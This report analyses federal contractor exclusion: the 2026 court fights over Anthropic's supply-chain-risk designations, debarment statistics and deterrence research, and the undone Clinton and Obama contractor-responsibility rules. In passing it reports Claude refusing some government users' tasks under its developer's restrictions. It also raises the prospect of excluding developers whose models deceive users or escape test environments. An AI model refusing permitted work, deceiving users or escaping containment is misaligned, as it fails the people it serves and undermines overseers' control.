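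The injunction could not affect the section 4713 designation, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The department therefore kept removing Claude even though Anthropic had won in California.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and stretched section 3252 beyond its meaning. By then the department had backed away from its main technical claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model. The department and its cloud providers independently tested each new version before it went into use, and Michael did not explain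 in his memo why that testing was inadequate.

Lin also found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered. This is the easiest mistake to avoid. An official who wants a designation to survive review should document each alternative, such as further testing or refusing a single model, and explain why it would not work.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was the least defensible part. Section 3252 covers national security systems, and it gives the Secretary no power to stop a defense contractor from using Claude to run its own payroll. The government's lawyers did not defend the ban as written. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general license to write software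 for a national security system. The designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular department project.

Customers had reacted to the post, not to the lawyers' later reading of it. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about their association with it, and one partner switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. An official who announces a broader exclusion than the law allows can do harm that a later clarification does not undo.

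*Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticized the thin evidence and the use of social media to attack a company. Without Hegseth's post, Anthropic would have had much less evidence of retaliation.

### What "manipulate" and "deny" mean

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges disagreed mostly about how section 4713 defines a supply chain risk. The statute defines it as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The person must do so in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works.

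Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the two main verbs their broad dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, he read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Under that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks controls the product so that it declines to do something. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

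This reading depends on treating Anthropic's contract terms and Claude's training as parts of one problem. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin had given that case little weight because Anthropic had worked to fix the problem and nobody at the agency thought it was malicious.

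Katsas also addressed the point that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model. He wrote that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes in training.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson interpreted the same verbs by looking at the words around them. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe the work of spies and saboteurs, so she thought "manipulate" must also refer to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in its contracts. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

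The wording gives each side some support. Congress wrote "an adversary" in section 3252 and "any person" in the later law, which suggests it wanted the later law to cover more people. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But "any person" defines who can create the risk, not how they create it. An employee or a criminal gang can sabotage software as deliberately as a foreign government can. Henderson's reading also keeps the ordinary meaning of a supply chain attack, while the majority's could make almost any software license with a usage limit a national security risk.

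In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) made the related criticism that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind supported a different reading.

### Notice and free speech

Hegseth had cited urgency to avoid giving Anthropic advance notice. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3, so it could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also rejected the due process claim, reasoning that the need for speed justified hearing from Anthropic afterward.

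This reasoning makes the notice requirement easy to ignore. An agency that excludes a supplier first and rejects its objections three months later can always argue that an earlier hearing would have ended the same way. A decision maker who has publicly called a decision final, as Hegseth had, is also less likely to change it. The department conceded procedural errors in the section 3252 process, and Lin held that those errors were not harmless.

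The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department still signed an agreement with it in July 2025. The department acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term.

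Lin noted that the usage limits were not new either. The department had worked under them for two years, and the threat of a designation came only after the argument became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's behavior in the press among its reasons.

The timing does not show whether the department acted because of Anthropic's final refusal or its public criticism, because Anthropic made both in the same statement. The memo is better evidence because it mentions the press, which a purely contractual dispute would not have required, so Lin's finding that speech played a substantial part seems right. It is harder to know whether the department would have acted anyway. Its lawyers said it would have, but they also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed, which implies that signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

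### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes its four arguments. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who show no hostility, and overlooked the department's own statements about Anthropic's speech. It also argues that Hegseth justified skipping notice in a single sentence, and that the company received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations do.

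Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. CCIA warned that the ruling leaves technology companies unsure whether an ordinary license term could get them excluded.

The petition still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The section 4713 designation stands until the court acts, but officials who rely on the majority's reading now risk that the decision will lose its force within months.

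### Would weak safeguards count?

If the majority's ruling survives, a later administration that wants to use section 4713 against a developer whose safeguards are too weak would not need to show that the developer meant any harm. It would still need to show that somebody might "manipulate" the product to interfere with how it works, and only some safety lapses fit that description.

| Problem | Majority's reading | Henderson's reading |
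|---|---|---|
| Poor security could let a foreign spy tamper with the model | Covered | Covered |
| The developer secretly trains the model to sabotage some government tasks | Covered | Covered |
| The developer openly forbids some government uses | Covered | Not covered |
| The model behaves unpredictably because of careless training | Arguable | Probably not covered |
| The model could help a member of the public make a biological weapon | Probably not covered | Not covered |
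| The developer skipped a promised test | Covered only if that leaves one of the covered risks in place | The same |

The first row is the most useful to a safety official, and it does not depend on the majority. The statute covers a risk from "any person", so the spy's bad motive is enough even if the developer was only careless. If a developer promised to protect its model's weights but left them exposed, an agency could reasonably fear that an intruder had planted a hidden behavior in the version the agency was about to install.

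Unpredictable behavior is the most contested case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". An official could use those remarks to justify excluding a developer whose models deceive users or escape from test environments. But remarks at argument are not part of a ruling, and failing to control a model is different from skillfully controlling it. The argument is also too broad, since every frontier model is a black box to its users.

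Most safety frameworks focus on the kind of lapse in the fifth row, which fits the statute worst. Anthropic's restrictions caused trouble under the statute because they made Claude refuse some requests, whereas a model with a missing safeguard usually refuses too little. Such a model may endanger the public while doing exactly what the agency asks, so nobody has denied or disrupted the agency's use of it.

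### The case against using it for safety

Someone who takes AI risk seriously might still want to use section 4713. It is quick and covers subcontracts, and the only court that can review its use gives the government considerable deference on national security. Suspension, by contrast, leaves existing contracts and many resale routes open. If an agency learns that an intruder has altered a model running on its networks, section 4713 is the right tool.

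With most safety lapses, an agency has time to send the developer a notice and read the reply. It usually learns about a skipped test, for example, weeks or months after the release. The reply matters because the facts are often technical and the developer knows them best. The government's central technical claim against Anthropic did not hold up once the two sides exchanged evidence. If the department had heard from the company first, it could have discovered the problem before it told every contractor to prepare to remove Claude.

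A designation also gives a developer little reason to improve. Unlike the debarment rules, neither section 3252 nor section 4713 sets an end date or lists reforms that count in a firm's favor. A developer that rebuilt its testing program after a designation could ask the agency head to reconsider, but the statute has no rules for handling the request.

The agency head must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. After a safety lapse, they usually are available, since the agency can refuse one model, demand the test records or suspend the firm. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over examining each use of Claude, so this requirement may not stop a determined official. Another court might enforce it more strictly, as Judge Lin did under section 3252.

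An agency that only wants a different supplier does not need this power. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observed that the department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, and described section 4713 as rarely used. Lin also stressed that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

The most serious objection comes from the Anthropic case itself. Under the majority's reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous tasks has created a risk that an agency head may act on. If a later official uses the same section against a developer whose model refuses too little, any developer could be excluded because its model refuses too much or too little, depending on who runs the agency. The easiest way to avoid exclusion would be to build whatever each administration wants. A safety framework is supposed to bind a developer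 even when a large customer would prefer otherwise, but a developer that expects to lose its federal business for refusing has a strong reason to write a framework that never requires it to refuse.

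## How often firms are excluded and whether it deters misconduct

The threat of exclusion can change a developer's behavior only if it believes that an agency might carry out the threat and that losing the business would hurt. Agencies exclude hundreds of people and companies a year, but few are large contractors, and the number of exclusion actions roughly halved between 2014 and 2023. Little research tests whether exclusion deters misconduct. A federal contract is a tiny share of revenue for the largest AI developers, so most of the threat comes from how other customers would respond.

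### The official counts

The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee (ISDC) has to report to Congress every year, but its reports run late. As of August 2026, the newest one in its *Reporting Archive* covered fiscal year 2023, which ended in September 2023. ISDC's *Section 873 Report to Congress* lists 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments and 1,009 debarments for that year. Agencies also signed 47 administrative agreements, accepted 15 voluntary exclusions and sent 97 pre-notice letters.

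The table compares those figures with earlier ones. The 2009 and 2019 figures come from ISDC (2021). The 2014 figures come from Project On Government Oversight's *Suspension and Debarment by the Numbers*, the National Law Review and Reed Smith's *Raising the Bar*. The 2020 figures come from the law firm Bradley (2022).

| Fiscal year | Suspensions | Proposed debarments | Debarments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
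| 2009 | 417 | 750 | 669 | 1,836 |
| 2014 | 1,009 | 2,241 | 1,929 | 5,179 |
| 2019 | 722 | 1,437 | 1,199 | 3,358 |
| 2020 | 415 | 1,317 | 1,256 | 2,988 |
| 2023 | 423 | 1,165 | 1,009 | 2,597 |

Administrative agreements are much rarer. Agencies signed 54 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The 2023 total was more than 70% below the 2021 total. It was also between 37% and 48% below the 2022 total, a range given here because the ISDC's report is inconsistent about the percentage. One large settlement can move these totals, because the ISDC counts an agreement once for each person or company it binds. In 2019, at least 31 of the 54 agreements were with individuals.

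### Differences between agencies

The Defense Department accounts for roughly 60% of the decline across the government. It took 2,130 actions in 2014, about 41% of the total, but only 590 in 2023.

The Department of Homeland Security took the most actions in 2023, with 315 debarments and 364 proposed debarments, but it signed only two agreements. The Navy signed 11 that year and issued 32 debarments. Inside Government Contracts' *Five Takeaways from the Annual Report on Suspension Debarment* (2019) described a similar contrast in 2018, when Homeland Security made one agreement and more than 300 exclusions. Agencies handle different kinds of cases, so this does not prove that Homeland Security is harsher, but a developer would still have reason to care which agency leads its case.

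GSA, which negotiates the OneGov deals for AI models, received 390 referrals in 2019 and 10 in 2023. Over the same period, its suspensions, proposed debarments and debarments fell from 227 to 46.

### Individuals, small firms and repeat entries

The ISDC counts actions, so a company that an agency suspends, proposes for debarment and then debars within one year is counted three times. Robbins and Nguyen (2025), in *Suspension And Debarment*, counted each excluded party once, using SAM.gov records from the agencies that matter most to contractors. They left Homeland Security out of their main count because its data are "especially noisy". According to Jenner & Block's *Suspension And Debarment*, a summary of the study, these agencies excluded 258 parties in fiscal 2025, down from 415 a year earlier and the lowest total in a decade of counting.

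According to Ouellette's *Avoiding Suspension and Debarment* (2026), only 78 of the 258 were firms that looked like government contractors. Another 135 were individuals, and 45 were "special entities", meaning companies with no obvious contracting business. Small American firms far outnumbered large ones. Robbins and Nguyen generally treat a firm as small if it has fewer than 100 employees or revenue below $10 million, so every frontier developer would be far too large to count as small.

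A single scandal can also distort a year's total. Robbins (2024) found in the previous edition of the study, *Suspension And Debarment*, that the Navy had acted against 48 companies in one corporate family over the "Fat Leonard" bribery case. The Navy appears to have finished with that case by 2025, which could account for about 30% of that year's drop.

Robbins and Nguyen, both former debarring officials, point out that agencies now often talk to firms before excluding them. That may explain part of the decline, but the ISDC's figures offer only mixed support for this explanation. Pre-notice letters rose 56% in the committee's joint report for 2021 and 2022, according to Law360's *How Gov't Use Of Suspension And Debarment Has Evolved*, and then fell by about 40% in 2023. Only 37 people or firms contacted an agency before receiving a notice in 2023, 42% fewer than in 2022.

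These counts seem to contradict McAdams and colleagues, who think exclusion has become more common under the Trump administration. This is partly because their examples include actions that affect only one program. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration suspended 1,091 firms from its 8(a) program, which reserves some contracts for disadvantaged small businesses, because they had not handed over documents. In March it moved to remove 628 of them from the program, according to SBA (2026). A firm that loses its place can still compete for other federal contracts.

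### Why some agencies rarely act

In GAO's *Suspension And Debarment* (2011), congressional auditors concluded that some agencies' programs needed more attention, and criticized those at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, HHS, and the State, Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The more active agencies had dedicated staff, detailed procedures and a working system for referring cases. Nextgov's *Feds doing a better job of sorting out bad contractors* (2014) reports that all six criticized agencies had since taken steps to adopt those features.

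GAO's follow-up found that the agencies' combined actions rose from 19 in 2009 to 271 in 2013, with the State Department's rising from 8 to 96. Contractor dishonesty is very unlikely to have increased 14-fold in four years, so the earlier inactivity probably reflected weak offices more than honest suppliers.

Increases in the number of exclusions do not always last. The Labor Department took no exclusion actions in 2014, 418 in 2019 and 161 in 2023. The State Department took only 25 in 2023.

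Agencies' debarring officials received 2,018 referrals in 2023 and declined only 56, so the usual obstacle to exclusion is that nobody sends a referral. A contracting officer may not recognize an AI developer's skipped safety test as something to refer. An agency that wants to be able to act on such lapses should tell its contracting officers which ones to refer and name someone who can help them prepare the file.

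GAO found in 2024 that agencies had also underreported contract terminations and administrative agreements to FAPIIS, the contractor integrity database. A contracting officer could therefore check the database as required and still miss a developer's earlier agreement.

### The evidence on deterrence

A low count could mean that the threat of exclusion deters misconduct so well that agencies seldom need to carry it out, or that firms have little to fear. Robbins suggests that contractors may have become more ethical, but he also lists poor referrals and a lack of staff as possible causes. The ISDC itself has argued that the number of exclusions does not measure success, as the Project On Government Oversight notes. To estimate deterrence, researchers would need to know how many firms committed misconduct and how many considered it but held back, and nobody records either number.

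Researchers have instead measured how much exclusion and related penalties cost firms. In *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (1999), the finance scholars Jonathan Karpoff, D. Scott Lee and Valaria Vendrzyk studied publicly traded military contractors that the press had linked to procurement fraud between 1983 and 1995. They measured how share prices moved on news of investigations, indictments and suspensions. Contractors outside the Defense Department's top 100 lost much more of their value than those inside it, and fared worse in later government business.

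Investors apparently expected the government to go easier on its main suppliers. If executives expected the same, the threat of exclusion would have deterred small contractors more than large ones. But share prices also reflect fines, legal costs and damage to reputation, and the study did not test whether other firms behaved better afterward.

In *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment* (2023), the economist Christiane Szerman used Brazilian administrative records to follow firms and their workers before and after debarment. Debarred firms cut jobs and were more likely to shut down or leave the formal economy. Their workers' earnings fell, so employees who had done nothing wrong bore part of the cost. These results may not apply to AI developers, which get most of their income from private customers.

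In *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (2017), the economists Emmanuelle Auriol and Tina Søreide use a theoretical model in which a firm weighs the gain from corruption against the future contracts it could lose. The threat of exclusion is therefore weak when those contracts are worth little. They also warn that excluding a firm leaves fewer bidders, which can make it easier for the rest to collude. That risk deserves attention in AI because only a few frontier developers sell to the government.

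All such research has a selection problem, because the excluded firms are those that got caught, that an agency chose to pursue and that failed to settle in time. A firm that shrinks after debarment might have shrunk anyway, perhaps because the managers who allowed the fraud were also running the business badly. If large firms that sign agreements behave well afterward, the agreements may have worked, or officials may have offered them to firms that were already reforming.

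A better test would compare agencies instead of firms. When the agencies GAO criticized built up their programs after 2011, researchers could have checked whether misconduct by their contractors fell relative to misconduct by other agencies' contractors. Even that test would be difficult because an agency that looks harder for misconduct usually finds more of it.

### What a frontier developer stands to lose

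OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department had a ceiling of $200 million. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) put the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion. If OpenAI lost a $200 million contract, and the department would have spent the full amount in one year, the loss would equal 0.4% of that revenue, or about a day and a half of sales. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.002% of that revenue, or about 11 minutes of sales.

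Other customers might leave too. Foreign and state governments could cancel contracts, and regulated customers such as banks and hospitals might avoid a supplier that the US government considers untrustworthy. There are no public data on how many customers would leave, so the table shows three hypothetical cases.

| Revenue lost in one year | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
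| Federal contract | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Other governments' contracts | $50 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| Regulated customers | $50 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $300 million | $900 million | $3.2 billion |
| Share of $50 billion | 0.6% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

In the low and middle cases, regulated customers provide 10% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI loses 1% of that business in the low case and 10% in the middle case. In the high case, they provide 20%, and OpenAI loses a quarter of it. The result depends mostly on this assumption. Debarment does not require a bank or hospital to change suppliers, so the high case would probably happen only if regulators or insurers treated the exclusion as a warning.

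Anthropic's estimate that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 shows that the high case is conceivable. But that estimate covered the effects of a presidential order, a supply chain risk designation and Hegseth's public ban on commercial dealings with the company, which together sent a stronger signal than an ordinary debarment would.

The developer would also consider what it gains from the lapse. If skipping a safety test let OpenAI release a model early, and the model raised revenue by 5%, each day gained would be worth about $6.8 million. A 30-day head start would then bring in slightly more than the $200 million contract. If OpenAI saw only a one in ten chance of exclusion, its expected loss from that contract would be $20 million, which a head start of about three days would offset. At the same odds, offsetting the expected loss would take 13 days in the middle case and 47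 days in the high case.

The chance of exclusion matters as much as its cost, and based on the official counts, a large developer has little reason to think that chance is high. Better detection would strengthen the threat even if the penalty stayed the same. A longer exclusion would also strengthen it, since a full three-year debarment could roughly triple the loss. However, the large contractors that agencies have excluded usually settled much sooner.

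The effect of exclusion depends most on the developer's size. A company with $1 billion in revenue would lose 20% of it if it lost a $200 million contract. Exclusion may therefore deter a small AI company from neglecting safety but barely affect the larger developers with the most capable models.

If officials debar the executive who ordered an unsafe release as well as the company, that executive may struggle to find a senior job at any company that sells to the government, however rich the former employer is. Agencies already exclude individuals more often than firms. Robbins warns that excluding individuals can seem punitive, so an official would need evidence that the executive still poses a risk to the government.

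## Two contractor rules that were issued and then undone

Contracting officers seldom refuse a firm because it broke the law in other parts of its business. The Clinton and Obama administrations each issued a rule to change that, but neither survived. The next administration suspended the Clinton rule less than eleven weeks after it took effect. A federal judge blocked most of the Obama rule the day before it was due to take effect, and Congress then repealed it. A rule requiring contracting officers to weigh AI safety violations would work similarly, so it could fail for the same reasons.

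### The Clinton rule

In February 1997 Vice President Al Gore told leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, that the government would require contracting officers to consider a firm's labor record. The Congressional Research Service's *The Contractor Responsibility Regulation* reports that GAO had found 80 federal contractors that violated the National Labor Relations Act, the main law on union rights, and that these firms received more than $23 billion in fiscal 1993, about 13% of all contract money. A second GAO study found that 261 contractors with workplace safety citations had received $38 billion in one year.

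The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Responsibility, Labor Relations Costs* (2000) gave a reason for this. The law requires a "satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics", but nobody had told contracting officers what that meant, so they were reluctant to refuse anyone on that ground. The final rule, published on December 20, 2000, listed the evidence they had to consider, from most to least important:

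1. convictions and civil judgments for contract fraud, bid rigging, bribery, false statements and similar offenses
2. indictments for those offenses
3. felony convictions and indictments, civil judgments won by the United States, and rulings by federal administrative judges or boards, under tax, labor, environmental, antitrust or consumer protection law.

Officers also had to consider "all relevant credible information", but give the greatest weight to violations adjudicated in the past three years. One violation would not normally justify refusing a firm. Officers had to consider any administrative agreement, and they were supposed to consult a lawyer before refusing a firm over its integrity. Bidders ticked a box to certify whether they had a record of the listed kinds, and gave details only if an officer asked.

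The new part of that certification covered civil cases only if the United States had brought them, so a California judgment against an AI developer for misleading consumers would not have triggered it. A contracting officer who knew about the judgment would still have had to consider it.

### The "blacklisting" charge

Business groups called the rule a blacklist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce counted more than 300 statutes that a contracting officer might have to consider. Companies feared that unions and competitors would send accusations to these officers, and that they could lose their federal business over any dispute with a regulator.

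Two agencies also objected. GSA warned that contracting officers would not "have a 'feel' for how serious many of the offenses are". The Environmental Protection Agency argued that debarment was a more efficient way to deal with the same misconduct.

The FAR Council replied that a firm's absence from the list of debarred companies does not prove that it is honest. It also pointed out that each refusal would cover only one contract, and that a rejected firm would learn the reasons and could challenge them. These points were a fair answer to the blacklisting charge, but they did not answer GSA's objection, because a lawyer in the contracting office may know no more about pollution law than the officer does.

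In July 2000 the House of Representatives voted 228 to 190 to deny funds for the rule, but the final spending bill did not include the measure. Two days after the rule appeared, the Business Roundtable and other trade groups sued in the federal district court in Washington. They argued that its standards were arbitrary and that the government had understated the paperwork, which the FAR Council estimated at 505,000 extra hours a year.

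### How the next administration removed it

The rule took effect on January 19, 2001, President Clinton's last full day in office. On January 31, a GSA official authorized civilian agencies to ignore it through a "class deviation", a device meant for trying out new purchasing methods. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service advised senators that a court could well find this unlawful. The Defense Department, the largest buyer, did not authorize a deviation.

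The FAR Council suspended the rule properly on April 3. It explained that officers lacked training and that firms had not had time to build systems to track their own violations, even though a false certification could be a crime. It received 4,698 comments on its proposal to revoke the rule, and revoked it on December 27. The Council wrote in *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Responsibility, Labor Relations Costs* (2001) that "we support the objective but find the vehicle unworkable and defective".

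A year earlier the council had insisted that debarment could not replace an officer's judgment of a firm's integrity, but now it called debarment the proper tool. Government Executive's *Bush administration scraps contractor responsibility rule* (2001) gives an example of relying on debarment. In March 2001 the Army awarded a $33 million logistics contract to a company that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had accused of widespread discrimination. The Army had checked only that the company was not on the list of excluded firms.

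GAO's *Government Contracting* (2002) suggests that the rule would have caught very few firms. Its auditors examined 16,819 companies that won sizable contracts in fiscal 2000 and found only 39 with a recent ruling against them under the laws they checked. Seven of those would have had to report it on the certification. Another 3,403 companies, about a fifth, had been involved in enforcement cases, but most of those cases ended, usually in a settlement, before anyone ruled on whether the company had broken the law. The auditors matched records by company name and probably missed some violators.

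### What Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces required

President Obama tried again on July 31, 2014, with Executive Order 13673, "Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces". It covered only labor law but reached much weaker evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces Executive Order* lists the 14 federal laws and orders it covered:

- **Pay and leave:** the Fair Labor Standards Act, the Davis-Bacon Act, the Service Contract Act, the Family and Medical Leave Act, and an order setting a minimum wage for contractors
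- **Safety, farm work and unions:** the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Migrant and Seasonal Agricultural Worker Protection Act, and the National Labor Relations Act
- **Discrimination:** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act, the Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act, and Executive Order 11246 on equal employment opportunity.

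Bidders had to disclose civil judgments, arbitration awards and "administrative merits determinations" against them. The last term covered an enforcement agency's findings even if they were still "subject to appeal or further review", according to J. J. Keller's *22.2002 Definitions*. The contracting officer then decided, with help from a labor compliance advisor, whether the violations were serious, repeated, willful or pervasive enough to count against the bidder. A firm with a bad record could sign a labor compliance agreement, promising the enforcement agency that it would fix the problem.

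| | Clinton rule | Obama rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Above $100,000 | $50 million or more at first, then above $500,000 |
| Look-back period | Three years | One year at first, rising to three |
| Weakest evidence a bidder had to report | A pending felony indictment | An agency finding still open to appeal |
| Who advised the officer | Agency lawyers | Labor compliance advisors |
| Official cost estimate | 505,000 extra hours a year | $474 million in the first year |
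| How it ended | The FAR Council revoked it | Congress repealed it |

The final rule appeared on August 25, 2016, and was to take effect on October 25. Subcontractors would not have to disclose anything for another year, and would then report to the Labor Department instead of to the company that hired them.

### The supporters' evidence

DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces* (2016) cites GAO findings in support of the rule. GAO examined the 50 largest wage violations and the 50 largest workplace safety penalties between fiscal 2005 and 2009, and found that companies that later received new contracts were responsible for almost two-thirds of the wage violations and almost 40% of the safety penalties. GAO had concluded in the 1990s that officers already had the power to consider such violations but lacked the information to do so.

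Supporters argued that firms that mistreat workers also do poor work for the government. In 1985 the inspector general at the Department of Housing and Urban Development found a "direct relationship" between labor violations and construction defects on the department's projects. A 2003 study of 30 New York City construction contractors found that those with labor violations were more than five times as likely to get a low performance rating. In 2013 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, found that a quarter of the 28 federal contractors with the worst violations had significant performance problems.

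This evidence makes the connection plausible, especially in construction, where a firm that cheats its workers may also skimp on materials. But the samples are small, and a figure of one in four means little without the rate for contractors that obeyed the law. The rule also made firms disclose accusations still under appeal, but most of the studies looked at serious, closed cases and did not test whether such accusations predict poor work.

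### The due process case against it

Opponents objected that a firm could lose a contract over a finding it had no chance to contest. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas's *Memorandum and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2016), the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel files more than 1,200 complaints a year, and firms would have had to disclose each one before a judge heard it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issues more than 3,000 findings of reasonable cause a year but litigates about 150 cases.

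The government answered that most accusations are upheld. In fiscal 2015 the labor board's lawyers won 88% of their cases before the board and its judges, and appeals courts enforced 80% of the board's decisions at least in part. Disclosure did not automatically disqualify a firm. The firm could submit evidence of what it had fixed and keep that evidence confidential.

Those safeguards would have helped many firms, but some accusations are badly wrong. The court cited *Gate Guard Services v. Perez* (2015), in which the Labor Department pursued a company over unpaid wages. Five years after the investigation, an appeals court awarded the company its legal fees because officials had shredded notes, inflated the damages by about $4 million and kept litigating despite overwhelming evidence against their case. Under the 2016 rule, such a company might have lost contracts for years before it cleared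 its name.

An accusation also gives the accusing agency some leverage. *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, a commentary by the law firm Paley Rothman, reported that even before the rule was final, the labor board was using the broad definition to press contractors to settle. A firm might settle a weak case against it because fighting could cost more in lost contracts.

Contracting officers could already consider evidence that no court had tested, but the rule also made firms list such findings publicly, where every agency could see them.

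### The Texas injunction

On October 24, 2016, Judge Marcia Crone blocked most of the rule nationwide at the request of construction and security trade associations. Her decision was preliminary, so she had to find only that the challengers were likely to win, which she did on five grounds.

Crone held that the procurement law behind the order did not authorize the disclosure and disqualification requirements. The labor laws also set their own procedures and penalties. Where Congress wanted violators debarred, it had said so and required a full hearing first. She relied on *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of the National Labor Relations Act. The Court treated that policy as regulation rather than an ordinary choice of supplier.

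**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Crone compared the rule to one the D.C. Circuit had struck down, which required companies to disclose their use of minerals from war zones. She wrote that contractors would have to "publicly condemn" themselves over accusations they disputed. The agencies had argued that the name of a law, a case number, a date and the name of the body that ruled were not sensitive.

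Firms would have had to defend themselves to contracting officers against findings they had not yet been able to contest at a hearing, which raised a due process concern.

**Arbitrary decision-making.** The government expected the rule to cost about $474 million in its first year, nearly all of it paid by contractors, but could not quantify the benefits. Labor compliance advisors needed no legal training and had three business days to analyze violations of 14 complex laws. Congress had already refused to fund the Labor Department office that was supposed to train them.

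**Arbitration.** The rule barred firms with noncommercial contracts above $1 million from requiring employees to agree in advance to arbitrate discrimination and sexual assault claims. Crone held that this conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act.

She left in place a requirement that contractors show workers how they had calculated their pay.

A judge might find it harder to block a rule nationwide today, because the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). But the Court did not decide whether a judge can set aside an entire agency rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, so one lawsuit could still stop a rule from applying to anyone.

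### Repeal, and the bar on a similar rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent rule with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. The House voted 236 to 187 to cancel the Fair Pay rule on February 2, 2017, and the Senate voted 49 to 48 to do the same on March 6. President Trump signed the resolution on March 27 and revoked the Obama order the same day.

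The act also prevents an agency from reissuing a canceled rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law specifically authorizes it. The act does not define that phrase. In 2017 Congress also canceled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on payments by oil and mining companies to governments. A statute still required the commission to have such a rule, and it adopted a different version in 2020.

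The bar probably does not cover an AI safety rule, because such a rule would involve different laws and different reasons. The risk would be greater if the drafters copied the 2016 text, including its disclosure of findings under appeal, its advisors and its compliance agreements, and changed only the list of laws. The Clinton rule is a safer model because the FAR Council revoked it through ordinary rulemaking, which creates no such bar.

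### The study Congress requested

Congress returned to the question for defense contractors while negotiating the defense authorization act for 2021. Lawmakers noted that GAO had found 417 contractors with willful or repeated wage violations. These were less than half of 1% of the Defense Department's suppliers, so the lawmakers suggested that more responsible firms could replace them. They asked the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of academics funded by the department, to study the effects of automatically debarring contractors with such violations.

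The study, finished in September 2022, advised against automatic debarment. Yukins and Drabkin, who led it, report in *Assessing Contractor Labor Law Violations Responsibility and Debarment* (2024) that four of the department's ten largest contractors had repeated or willful wage violations. Contractors with such violations received a quarter of the money that went to the top 100. A firm facing automatic debarment would also have less reason to settle, and if debarment put it out of business, its workers might never get their back pay.

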